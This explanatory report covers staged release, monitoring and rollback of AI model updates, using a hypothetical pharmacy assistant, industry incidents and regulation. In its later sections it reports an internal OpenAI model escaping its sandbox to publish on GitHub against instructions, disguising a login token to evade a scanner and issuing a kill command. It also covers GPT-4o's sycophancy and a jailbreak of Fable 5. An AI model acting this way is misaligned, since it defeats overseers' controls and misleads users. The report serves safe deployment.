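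Computers that came online after 05:27 were safe. Many that had already crashed kept loading the faulty file from disk at every start and crashing again before they could download the replacement. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart these computers on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi, so that the download might finish before the next crash. GeekWire reported that if this failed, someone had to start the computer in safe mode, a limited version of Windows, and delete the file. A computer with an encrypted disk could also need a recovery key.

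CrowdStrike began offering automated repairs on July 22. It measured the recovery by comparing how many Windows computers running Falcon were online with how many had been online before the update. The number passed 97 percent of its earlier level on July 24 and reached about 99 percent on July 29, ten days after the company withdrew the file. Microsoft later built quick machine recovery to deliver repairs to computers in this state.

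Releasing the file to a small group first would probably have exposed such a common fault within minutes. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1 percent of the 8.5 million devices that crashed and waited, only about 85,000 would have crashed. The company now releases rules to successively larger groups, waits after each step, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. It also corrected the number of fields and made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it.

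The pharmacy chain would repeat CrowdStrike's mistake if it released new weights in stages but let staff change the system prompt or dose limits for everyone at once. After its problems with Claude Code in 2026, Anthropic promised waiting periods and gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable, including changes to prompts.

### How long to wait

The candidate's faults will probably be much rarer than CrowdStrike's. As with test questions, a fault that affects a proportion p of conversations has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in about 3/p conversations. If the fault affects one conversation in 10,000, that is about 30,000 conversations. The chain gets 10,000 trial conversations a day with 1 percent of its customers in the first group, so it has to wait about three days.

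That assumes somebody recognises every failure. A parent who receives a wrong dose may never find out, or may blame the illness for the child's symptoms. If people recognise only one failure in five, the rate of recognised failures is one in 50,000, and the wait grows to about 15 days, during which about 15 customers would get a wrong answer.

The table applies the same calculation to a possible schedule, assuming that people recognise one failure in five.

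| Share of customers | Conversations a day | Length of stage | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 15 days | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 7 days | 1 in 47,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 7 days | 1 in 234,000 |

Releasing to a small group first limits the harm from slow reactions, but it does not reduce the number of failures that happen before somebody recognises one. On average, the fifth failure is the first to be recognised, whether the release serves 1 percent of customers or all of them. At one failure in 10,000 conversations, five failures take five days in the small group and 72 minutes at full scale. If a customer's report then takes two days to reach someone who can act on it, the candidate fails about two more times in the small group, but about 200 more times at full scale.

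A first group may be too small to show faults in rare kinds of conversation. If one conversation in 500 concerns an overdose, the first group has only 20 of these a day. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects one overdose conversation in 1,000, the chain would need 3,000 overdose conversations, which would take 150 days to collect, even if it recognised every failure. A shadow test could copy all 2,000 overdose conversations a day from the whole service and collect 3,000 in a day and a half, without showing anyone the candidate's answers. The pharmacists would then have to grade 3,000 answers or rely on an automatic grader with the biases described earlier.

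Some faults also take time to appear, no matter how many customers are included. Each stage should include a weekend, when parents may ask different questions, and last long enough for customers to return to old conversations.

A slow release does harm when the update is an urgent safety patch. Suppose the current release gives 100 dangerous answers a day and a patch would prevent them all. Limiting the patch to 1 percent of customers for 15 days would let the other 99 percent receive 1,485 dangerous answers. The chain should widen such a patch faster than in the table, or put the other customers in restricted mode until they get it.

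### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Anthropic tests changes on small groups before releasing them widely, yet in August and September 2025 three faults in its serving software took 8 to 30 days to find and reverse. Anthropic's postmortem gives two start dates for one of them, a compiler fault.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or rolled back | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | September 4 | 30 |
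| Wrong characters appeared in answers | August 25 | September 2 | 8 |
| The compiler dropped the most probable word (Claude Haiku 3.5) | August 25 or 26 | September 4 | 9 or 10 |
| The same compiler fault, suspected in Claude Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 | September 12 | 17 or 18 |

The routing fix took until September 18 to reach every cloud platform that sells access to the model.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent. *Model output quality* (2025), a log on Anthropic's public status page, shows that the company had identified the causes by September 12.

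Its evaluations missed the problem partly because the model often recovers from a single mistake, so a damaged answer could still score well. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. The compiler fault was especially hard to reproduce because the same question could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

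The company also had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, engineers did not immediately link them to that day's routine traffic change, which had sent more requests to the wrong servers.

For 24 days before then, the routing fault had affected about 0.8 percent of requests, which is close to the size of the chain's first group. But nobody had set those requests apart or compared their answers with the rest. A small group is useful only if the operator records which release and server handled each conversation. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and has added a test for unexpected characters.

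Anthropic reversed or fixed the three Claude Code changes of March and April 2026 after 34, 15 and 4 days, so detection was not consistently faster than the year before.

### Writing the rollback rule

If staff wait until a fault appears before deciding how serious it must be, they may argue while customers get bad answers, or excuse a release they have worked on for months. The chain should write its rule before the first customer sees the candidate. For the first group, it might look like this:

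| Part of the rule | The chain's choice |
|---|---|
| Measures | Dangerous answers confirmed by a pharmacist, complaints, and the share of questions that the assistant refuses |
| Thresholds | One dangerous answer, 130 complaints in a day, or 780 in a week |
| Time windows | Continuous for dangerous answers, one day and seven days for complaints |
| Who decides | Software returns the group to release 41, and an engineer and a pharmacist decide whether to try again |
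| If monitoring fails | No widening, and a return to release 41 after two hours without data |

The complaint thresholds are based on the assumption that 1 percent of conversations with release 41 lead to a complaint. At 10,000 conversations a day, the chain would expect 100 daily complaints, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the candidate is no worse, chance alone will produce 130 or more complaints on about 0.2 percent of days, which gives a 6 percent chance of a false alarm in 30 days. But if the candidate raises the average by a fifth, to 120 complaints a day, the count will reach 130 on only about one day in five.

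An unchanged release is expected to draw 700 complaints over a week, with a standard deviation of 26. A candidate that raises complaints by a fifth will reach the weekly threshold of 780 about 98 percent of the time. The weekly count is better than the daily count for catching a mild fault, but the daily count is better if the fault is sudden and severe.

Complaints also rise and fall for other reasons, such as a flu season. The chain should therefore base each day's expected number on complaints from customers still using release 41, because the same flu season affects them.

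The rule counts refusals because a release can avoid dangerous answers by refusing to answer at all. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe missing a similar problem with simulated robots. Their safety layer prevented 98 to 100 percent of rule violations on five of six tasks, mostly by cancelling the robot's movements. The layer appeared to work almost perfectly because their original evaluation counted violations but not completed tasks.

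The rule needs to cover missing data separately because a failed monitor and a perfect release can look the same on a chart of complaints. A computer that crashes before it connects to the network can't report the crash. The chain can test its monitoring by submitting a fake complaint every hour and raising an alarm if it doesn't arrive.

The threshold of one dangerous answer suits only the early stages. Release 41 also gives dangerous answers on rare occasions, so a single one among a million conversations a day may not mean that the candidate is worse. At full scale, the chain should compare how often the two releases give dangerous answers, and investigate each one.

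### Automatic and human decisions

Software can start a rollback in seconds, but it may react to a false alarm. A person can investigate first, but the faulty release keeps running in the meantime. Let q be the probability that an alarm is real, D the cost of each hour on a faulty release, t the hours a person needs to decide, and F the cost of an unnecessary rollback. If the person always decides correctly, an automatic rollback is cheaper when

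q × D × t > (1 − q) × F

Suppose the chain estimates that an hour on a faulty release costs $5,000 and an unnecessary rollback costs $2,000. At night, an engineer needs two hours to wake up and investigate, so waiting costs $10,000 if the alarm is real. Automatic rollback is then better if more than one alarm in six is real. During the day, staff can decide in six minutes, so waiting costs $500, and automatic rollback is better only if more than four in five alarms are real.

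A false alarm does more harm at later stages. Moving 1 percent of customers back to release 41 causes little trouble, but moving everyone back during the evening peak would leave 1,000 customers with the dose calculator, because release 41 can hold only 9,000 conversations at once. The chain could therefore let software roll back the first group but ask a person to confirm a full rollback. The software would proceed without confirmation if the alarm concerned dangerous answers or nobody responded within ten minutes.

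Stopping a release from reaching more users does little harm at any stage, so software can do it automatically whenever an alarm goes off. Expanding the release should require a person's approval, because an unsafe update may set off no alarms if they don't measure the right thing.

### Testing before activation or rolling back afterwards

An operator with limited time might want to rely on a good rollback system instead of running some of the tests before release. Qin and colleagues compared the two approaches in their robot experiments on skill modules. A simulated robot with two arms learned to put a peg in a hole, and each round of training produced a new version of its skills. In three of the 13 rounds, the researchers replaced the new version with one damaged with random noise. They ran the experiment four times, which gave 12 damaged versions for each approach.

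With a check before activation, the system tried the new and current versions 30 times each and activated the new one only if its average score was no more than 10 percent lower. With rollback alone, it activated every version and restored the previous one if the score fell more than 15 percent below the median of the last three.

| | Check before activation | Rollback afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged versions caught | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
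| Average drop in score after a damaged version | None | 17.6% |
| Undamaged versions rejected or reversed | 22.5% | None |

The researchers chose enough noise to push the damaged versions well past the 10 percent limit, which makes the check's perfect result less impressive. The share of undamaged versions it rejected is more informative. That share ranged from zero in two runs to 50 percent in another, and nobody knows how many of the rejected versions were real improvements.

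All three damaged versions that rollback missed came from the same run, where the score fell by only 6 to 13 percent. In another test with weaker noise, the rule missed every version whose damage lowered the score by less than 15 percent, as expected from its threshold. Because the rule compares each score with recent ones, it could also let small losses build up. Comparing with a fixed reference release, as Lonkar does, would prevent this.

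The experiment covers four runs of one simulated task, so its exact rates won't carry over to a language model. But it will probably still be true that a check can stop a bad release before it reaches anyone, while a rollback starts only after the release has done some harm. The chain needs both, since a check can't detect a fault that appears only in live use.

### When conditions change after activation

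A rollback may fail even when the operator decides on it in time. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin and colleagues activated new versions of a simulated robot's skills, then worsened its working conditions by adding noise to its sensors, delaying its motors, changing the objects it had to handle, or doing all three at once. They made 48 rollback attempts in each of five runs and counted an attempt as successful if it returned the robot to safe operation.

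The success rate was about 80 percent overall and ranged from 78.3 to 81.7 percent across the four conditions. The researchers estimate that it would have fallen to 58.3 percent if they had activated each version without first checking that the system could still recover from that version's failure. They calculated this figure mostly from the full system's records, without rerunning the whole experiment.

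One reason a rollback fails may be that the old version also has to work in the new conditions. Restoring last month's software doesn't repair a sensor that has become unreliable. If a supplier has changed the format of the medicines database, release 41 may misread it just as release 42 did.

The study used one robot at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when hundreds of machines have to roll back at the same time. Its simulator could also restore the robot's position instantly, but a real arm that fails while holding an object has to reach a safe position first.

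## Carrying out a rollback and restoring service

Suppose the candidate serves 1 percent of the pharmacy chain's customers for 15 days and then moves to 10 percent. Three days later, a pharmacist finds a reply from the candidate telling a parent not to worry about a child's overdose. Under the chain's rollback rule, the staff have to return 30 of the 300 servers to release 41. They also have to find other families who got bad advice and correct any records that the candidate changed.

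### Eight steps in order

The chain could write its procedure like this:

1. Stop the rollout. The staff cancel the next stage and sign new metadata that no longer offers the candidate. Otherwise a server coming back from repairs might install it that evening.
2. Limit the harm. Restricted mode sends overdose questions to pharmacists while the engineers prepare the switch.
3. Preserve the evidence. The engineers save the logs, the manifest and the conversations that revealed the fault, and keep one isolated server with the candidate still loaded. Restarting a server erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of a serving fault.
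4. Switch the whole release. Every part goes back together, under release 41's manifest.
5. Confirm that every server has switched.
6. Repair the data that the candidate left behind.
7. Tell customers what happened, on which dates, and what they should do.
8. Set the conditions for trying again.

A parent whose child is in danger needs a warning right away, before the general notice in step 7. The candidate has handled about 450,000 conversations, of which about 900 concerned an overdose. Ten pharmacists can read those 900 in three hours, at two minutes each. They should start with the newest, because treatment is more likely to help a child who took the medicine an hour ago.

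Some customers will be in the middle of a conversation when their server switches back to release 41. Letting them finish first would keep them on the faulty candidate for longer. If release 41 takes over instead, it treats the candidate's false reassurance in the transcript as its own earlier answer and may repeat it. The chain should therefore pass open conversations about overdoses to a pharmacist.

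### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI tests many small changes to a model independently and then combines them. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic (excessively flattering and agreeable), combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

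The combined model generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test before release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who talked with the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

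*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to flatter users and keep them talking, and that employees set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. But users in the trial were more likely to come back to this version every day, and OpenAI gave that more weight than the concerns about its tone.

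| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded, after two days of monitoring, that the model was not behaving as expected, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Announced that it had reverted the update |

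OpenAI had completed the release by Friday, so on Sunday it had no rollout left to stop. The new system prompt was a quick way to reduce the harm while the company prepared the rollback. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than further training does. The original prompt may have been part of the problem, in which case restoring only the old weights would have left part of the fault in place. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects".

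The full rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates, which included the March version, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It had no release test for sycophancy, so it could not have vetted any fallback for this fault.

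### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely. It also promised to test for sycophancy, improve its other tests, give more weight to experts' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

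There is good evidence that OpenAI introduced a sycophancy test. The GPT-5 system card reports scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training the GPT-5 model, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the scorer. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users.

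The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggests that bad behaviour can now block a launch. But OpenAI released GPT-5's main chat model despite statistically significant regressions in two categories of forbidden content. It judged the failures in one category low in severity and promised to improve both.

OpenAI's record on telling users about changes is mixed. Its *Model Release Notes* list known limitations for a voice update in June 2025, but none for four updates to its Instant chat models between February and May 2026. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned in its Extended setting. It restored the old level on February 4, and the notes describe the reduction only in that day's entry. The notes list no early trial by volunteers, though OpenAI could have run one without including it.

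The same notes also record that on June 6, 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model that it had deployed less than a week earlier in an attempt to improve the length of the model's answers. OpenAI withdrew it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in answers flagged for their content.

### Confirming which release is running

A model's name is weak evidence of which weights are in use. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o under the existing name chatgpt-4o-latest.

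The chain can check its own servers with hardware attestation. As a server starts, each program hashes the next program or file before loading it. A security chip combines each hash h with the value r already in a protected register:

new r = SHA-256(r followed by h)

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, and a changed, missing or reordered file produces a different final value. To check a server, the chain's monitoring system sends it a fresh random number, which prevents the server from reusing an old report. The chip signs this number together with the register's value, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The monitoring system then checks the signature and compares the value with the one it expects for release 41.

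Like the loader's check, attestation misses a system prompt that the server fetches later. It may also miss an attacker who takes control of a running program, because the register can stay unchanged. The report shows that a genuine machine loaded release 41, but a different machine might be answering customers. To rule this out, the report has to include the key that encrypts the customers' connection. If the weights run on a separate graphics processor, that processor needs protection and attestation too.

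Someone without access to the hardware can check which model is running by comparing answers. Suppose the chain finds 20 questions on which release 41 advises calling a pharmacist 90 percent of the time and the candidate does so 30 percent of the time. It asks each question once and concludes that release 41 is running if at least 13 answers give this advice. If the answers are independent, the chain will wrongly reject release 41 in about one of every 2,400 tests of that release, and wrongly accept the candidate in about one of every 780 tests of the candidate.

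These figures apply to a single server. If one of the 300 servers still runs the candidate and the chain sends the 20 questions through the public website, there is a 6 percent chance that any of them reaches that server. The chain therefore has to send all 20 questions directly to each server, for a total of 6,000.

The comparison also can't detect a small change that doesn't affect these 20 answers, or a backdoor that activates only on a trigger the questions don't contain. A dishonest provider could recognise the test questions and send only those to the right model. A failed test doesn't identify the cause, since a different system prompt can change the answers as much as different weights can.

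### What restoring the weights leaves behind

After every server has switched, release 41 still has to work with what the candidate wrote and did.

| Left behind | Effect after the rollback | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories about customers | Release 41 treats a wrong note as fact | Check or delete the candidate's notes |
| Cached answers to common questions | Customers keep getting the candidate's answers | Empty the cache |
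| A rebuilt search index | Searches return the wrong passages | Restore or rebuild the old index |
| Records in a new format | Release 41 misreads them | Convert them back |
| Conversations saved for training | The next fine-tune may learn the fault | Mark and exclude them |
| Messages, orders and transfers | People may already have acted on them | Send a correction or take a new action |

The April 25 update to GPT-4o also changed when the model saved memories, according to the release notes. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not say whether it checked the memories saved during the few days the update was live.

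The serving software has a second kind of cache, which stores the model's intermediate calculations for each open conversation to avoid repeating them. Release 41 can't safely use the candidate's calculations, because different weights produced them, so it has to process the text of the conversation again.

A search index can also be specific to one model. Many search programs use a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, then look for passages whose numbers resemble those of the question. If the candidate came with a new search model, release 41's searches won't match the new index. Keeping the old index until the chain no longer needs release 41 is better than rebuilding it, which would take 33 minutes for two million passages at 1,000 a second.

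### Three ways to repair data

A snapshot is a complete copy of the data at one moment. Restoring it removes everything the candidate wrote, but also every correct change customers and staff have made since. In this example, release 41 served at least 90 percent of customers throughout, so restoring a snapshot from before the trial would mostly destroy good records. The chain would do better to label every record with the release that wrote it. Staff could then find the candidate's changes and use the snapshot to look up the old values.

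A reversible migration is a change of data format that has a tested way to undo it. If the new format stores a child's weight as 44 with the unit "pounds", the reverse step converts it to 20 kilograms and puts that number in the field that release 41 reads. A migration that discards information can't be reversed exactly. The safest method is to add the new fields and keep filling in the old ones until no approved fallback needs them.

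A compensating action counteracts an earlier action without erasing it. If the candidate cancelled a prescription by mistake, the chain can issue a new one, though the patient may already have missed a dose. The repair program needs to record each compensating action it completes, because otherwise a patient may get two prescriptions if the program crashes halfway and restarts. When one action depended on another, the program should usually compensate for the later one first.

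Some actions have no adequate compensation. Lonkar warns that restoring an agent's configuration can't reverse them, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. OpenAI had told an internal model to post its results on a research problem only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the problem's instructions called for a submission on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and published its method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This disclosure did little harm, but OpenAI would have been equally unable to take back a leaked password or patient record.

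### Copies out of reach

Suppose the chain also keeps a tablet in each of 200 shops, with a small version of the assistant for use when the internet fails. A tablet that is offline during the rollback keeps running the faulty version until it reconnects. If each tablet had an independent 90 percent chance of connecting each day, only one in 1,000 would still have the faulty version after three days. In practice, the same few tablets will probably stay offline for weeks because they are in a drawer or in a shop with a bad connection.

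The chain can build an expiry rule into the tablets before shipping them. A tablet could stop answering dosage questions if it hasn't received a fresh signed approval for seven days. A shorter limit removes a faulty version sooner, but it also takes the assistant away from a shop during a long outage, when the staff need it. When a tablet reconnects, it should check for a withdrawal before it answers another question. If a tablet never reconnects, someone has to telephone the shop.

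A developer has even less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. If it found a dangerous fault in them, it could remove its download page, publish a warning and a corrected version, and ask hosting companies to take down their copies, but it could not return everyone to an earlier model the way it did with GPT-4o.

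Revoking the signature on open weights protects only people who check for revocations. A list of banned hashes misses fine-tuned, merged or compressed copies, because their hashes are different. Releasing the weights to a small group first offers little protection, since any member can pass them on to everybody. A developer who wants a trial period can offer the model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights.

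### Two withdrawals in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each withdrew a model in 2026 and later restored it, for very different reasons.

| | OpenAI's internal model | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had access | A limited group inside the company | The public |
| Why it was withdrawn | The model got around restrictions on its actions | The US government imposed export controls after learning of a jailbreak |
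| Main changes | Further training, new tests, a monitor and more user control | A new safety classifier |
| What allowed its return | OpenAI judged limited use acceptable after replaying past failures | The government lifted the controls |

The model that published its method on GitHub was OpenAI's. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using a login token to retrieve other systems' private solutions, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them as its program ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a check on single actions could miss the purpose. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session for the user to review. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks.

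Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, but OpenAI published no catch rate, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. One was a command to stop every process the model could stop on that machine, and it failed only because it timed out. By July 20, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. In September, OpenAI said it had added an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models.

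Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. On the afternoon of June 12, it received a US government order to cut off foreign nationals' access to the model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models remained available. Vercel, which resells access to AI models, told customers in its notice *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that they could use those models instead, but it could not say whether Fable 5 would return.

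Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. The company considered a recall unjustified but still trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

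The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own products the next day. Access through other companies' cloud platforms was to follow. Anthropic did not say whether the government had made the classifier a condition of lifting the controls. An operator that builds on another company's model can therefore lose access even when its own release has no fault, and it can't guarantee a return date by fixing anything itself. The pharmacy chain would need a fallback that doesn't depend on the same supplier, such as its dose calculator.

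The chain can set the conditions for its own candidate. It could require the engineers to explain and repair the false reassurance, and the candidate to pass the full safety tests on fresh questions. It should also replay each conversation that went wrong more than once. OpenAI notes that a replayed model may not repeat its earlier misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the original situation. If an unrepaired candidate gives the dangerous answer in 30 percent of replays, it has a 70 percent chance of passing one replay and about a 4 percent chance of passing nine in a row. A repaired candidate that meets these conditions should start again with 1 percent of customers.

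## What regulators require of updates and fallbacks

The pharmacy chain can set its own conditions for trying the candidate again, but if the assistant is regulated, the chain must also comply with the law. The closest rules cover vehicles, medical devices, high-risk AI systems and products that contain software. Some are binding duties, while others are guidance on what a regulator would accept, which an operator can usually depart from if it meets the underlying duty another way.

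### Vehicles and UN Regulation 156

*UN Regulation No. 156* covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that accept software updates. It binds makers in countries that apply it, including EU members but not the United States. In the EU, it first applied to new vehicle types in July 2022. Since July 7, 2026, it has also applied to new complete vehicles whose makers send updates after registration that affect approved characteristics, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency.

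A vehicle maker needs a certificate for its update process, valid for at most three years, and a separate approval for each vehicle type. For every update, it must record the purpose, the systems affected, their configuration before and after, and the vehicles that can take it. It must also assess whether the old test results still cover the updated vehicle. The approval authority tests a sample vehicle to verify that the maker has done what its documents describe.

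For updates sent over the air, the regulation also requires that the vehicle be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state after a failed or interrupted update. It defines a safe state as an operating mode "without an unreasonable level of risk". An update may start only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it and to recover if it fails. The maker must be able to tell the user whether the update succeeded.

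The regulation's definitions do not include "failed". Next to "interrupted", the word most naturally means an installation that does not finish. If a new driver-assistance model installs correctly and then brakes too late, this duty probably does not apply, though the maker may have to recall the vehicles under other safety rules. Because the requirement uses "or", a maker can comply without keeping any older version, as long as the vehicle can reach a safe state.

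These provisions come from the original text, in force since January 22, 2021. There is now a revised version, the 01 series of amendments, so anyone judging compliance has to check which version a vehicle's approval refers to. A UN interpretation document explains how manufacturers can show compliance, but following it is not mandatory. A proposal to align that document with the revision was under review in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026).

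### Medical devices and the FDA's change control plans

In the United States, many medical devices need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they go on sale, and again before a significant change. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise future changes in advance as part of a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Makers don't have to propose a plan, but those that rely on an authorised plan must follow it.

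The FDA recommends that a plan have three parts. For the medication assistant, they might look like this:

- **Planned modifications.** The chain will retrain the model on corrected calculations, so that dangerous errors with weights in pounds fall below one in 50,000 questions.
- **Modification protocol.** The chain states which data it will use, how it will retrain and test the model, what results count as a pass, and how it will deliver the update.
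- **Impact assessment.** The chain sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

The impact assessment would have to cover the chain's adapters for a friendlier tone and for shorter answers, which were each safe alone but might not be safe together.

The guidance also describes which types of change suit a plan, and Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes the same of the first final version. The changes have to be specific enough to test, and the device should keep its intended use. "Improve the assistant's answers" would be too vague. If the FDA had authorised the assistant only to give information about doses, diagnosing an overdose would be a new use.

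A change falls outside the plan if the plan doesn't describe it, or if the maker departs from the protocol. If the chain promised to test 3,000 varied overdose questions but tested only 500, or lowered the pass mark after seeing the results, the maker would have to apply the ordinary rules to the update, even if the plan had named that change. For a device cleared through the 510(k) route, which compares it with a similar device already on the market, the maker must file a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use.

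None of the plan's three parts is a rollback procedure, so the chain should write one into its protocol. Under 2017 FDA guidance on software changes, a change made only to return a device to the specification of its most recently cleared version probably doesn't need a new 510(k).

That advice concerns the specification, not the old files. Suppose the FDA cleared release 40, and the chain then made release 41 under its plan. Release 40 would be the most recently cleared version, but because of its dosage fault, reinstalling it would not make the assistant meet a specification that requires correct doses. Adding a new unit converter to release 40 would create another version, and the chain would have to show that it fits the plan or assess it under the ordinary rules.

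A rollback can create a legal duty to report. Under federal rules, a maker that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must generally report the correction to the FDA within ten working days of starting it. Withdrawing a release that reassures parents about overdoses would probably require a report, even if the rollback needed no new authorisation.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

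The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts its strictest product requirements on high-risk systems. An AI system that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. Software that recommends doses probably counts as high-risk under this rule. The Act also lists high-risk uses outside regulated products, such as ranking emergency patients by urgency.

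The EU postponed these requirements in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on July 8, changed the timetable:

| System | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

A system already on the market when the Act's requirements for it take effect generally has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterward. A large update could therefore bring an old system under the Act.

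The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude systems meant only for user assistance or convenience. This would not exempt an assistant that is itself a medical device. The chain could benefit from a different change, which lets the European Commission limit particular duties under the Act where product law already gives equivalent protection.

Once the requirements apply, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a modification to another company's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If the chain bought its assistant and fine-tuned it, the chain could become responsible for the whole system.

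The definition has no exception for safety patches, so the chain would do best to describe its expected patches, and the tests each must pass, in the technical documentation from the start. The Act expressly exempts such planned changes for systems that keep learning while in use, and the general definition appears to exempt them for other systems too.

A rollback to release 41 is likewise a planned change if the first assessment covered it. An unplanned rollback might itself be a substantial modification if release 41 lacks a classifier that the assessment of release 42 relied on. The chain could not wait for a new assessment during an emergency, so it would then have to use restricted mode or stop the assistant.

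Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. This duty is binding, but backups are only one way to meet it. Providers may use redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Recital 75 of the Act, which is explanatory and creates no duties, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that safely interrupts the system's operation. Replacing an AI assistant with a telephone number could fit that description.

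The phrase "as resilient as possible" gives an inspector no number to check. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, examines how hard such terms are to apply to machine learning and is meant to inform the standards and test methods that would make them measurable. Until those exist, providers have to choose their own measures and justify them.

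Under the Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Rolling back to an earlier release could count as the correction, but only if that release meets the requirements.

### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Most of its duties apply from December 11, 2027, but since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

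The Act does not usually cover ordinary websites. If the chain offered the assistant as a phone app, the Act would probably cover the app and any model on the chain's own servers that the app needs to work. The Act exempts devices regulated under EU medical device law, so it would not apply to the app if the app were such a device.

Makers must fix vulnerabilities without delay and distribute the fixes securely, generally free of charge. They must do this throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. Where appropriate, security updates must install automatically by default, but users must be able to opt out or postpone them.

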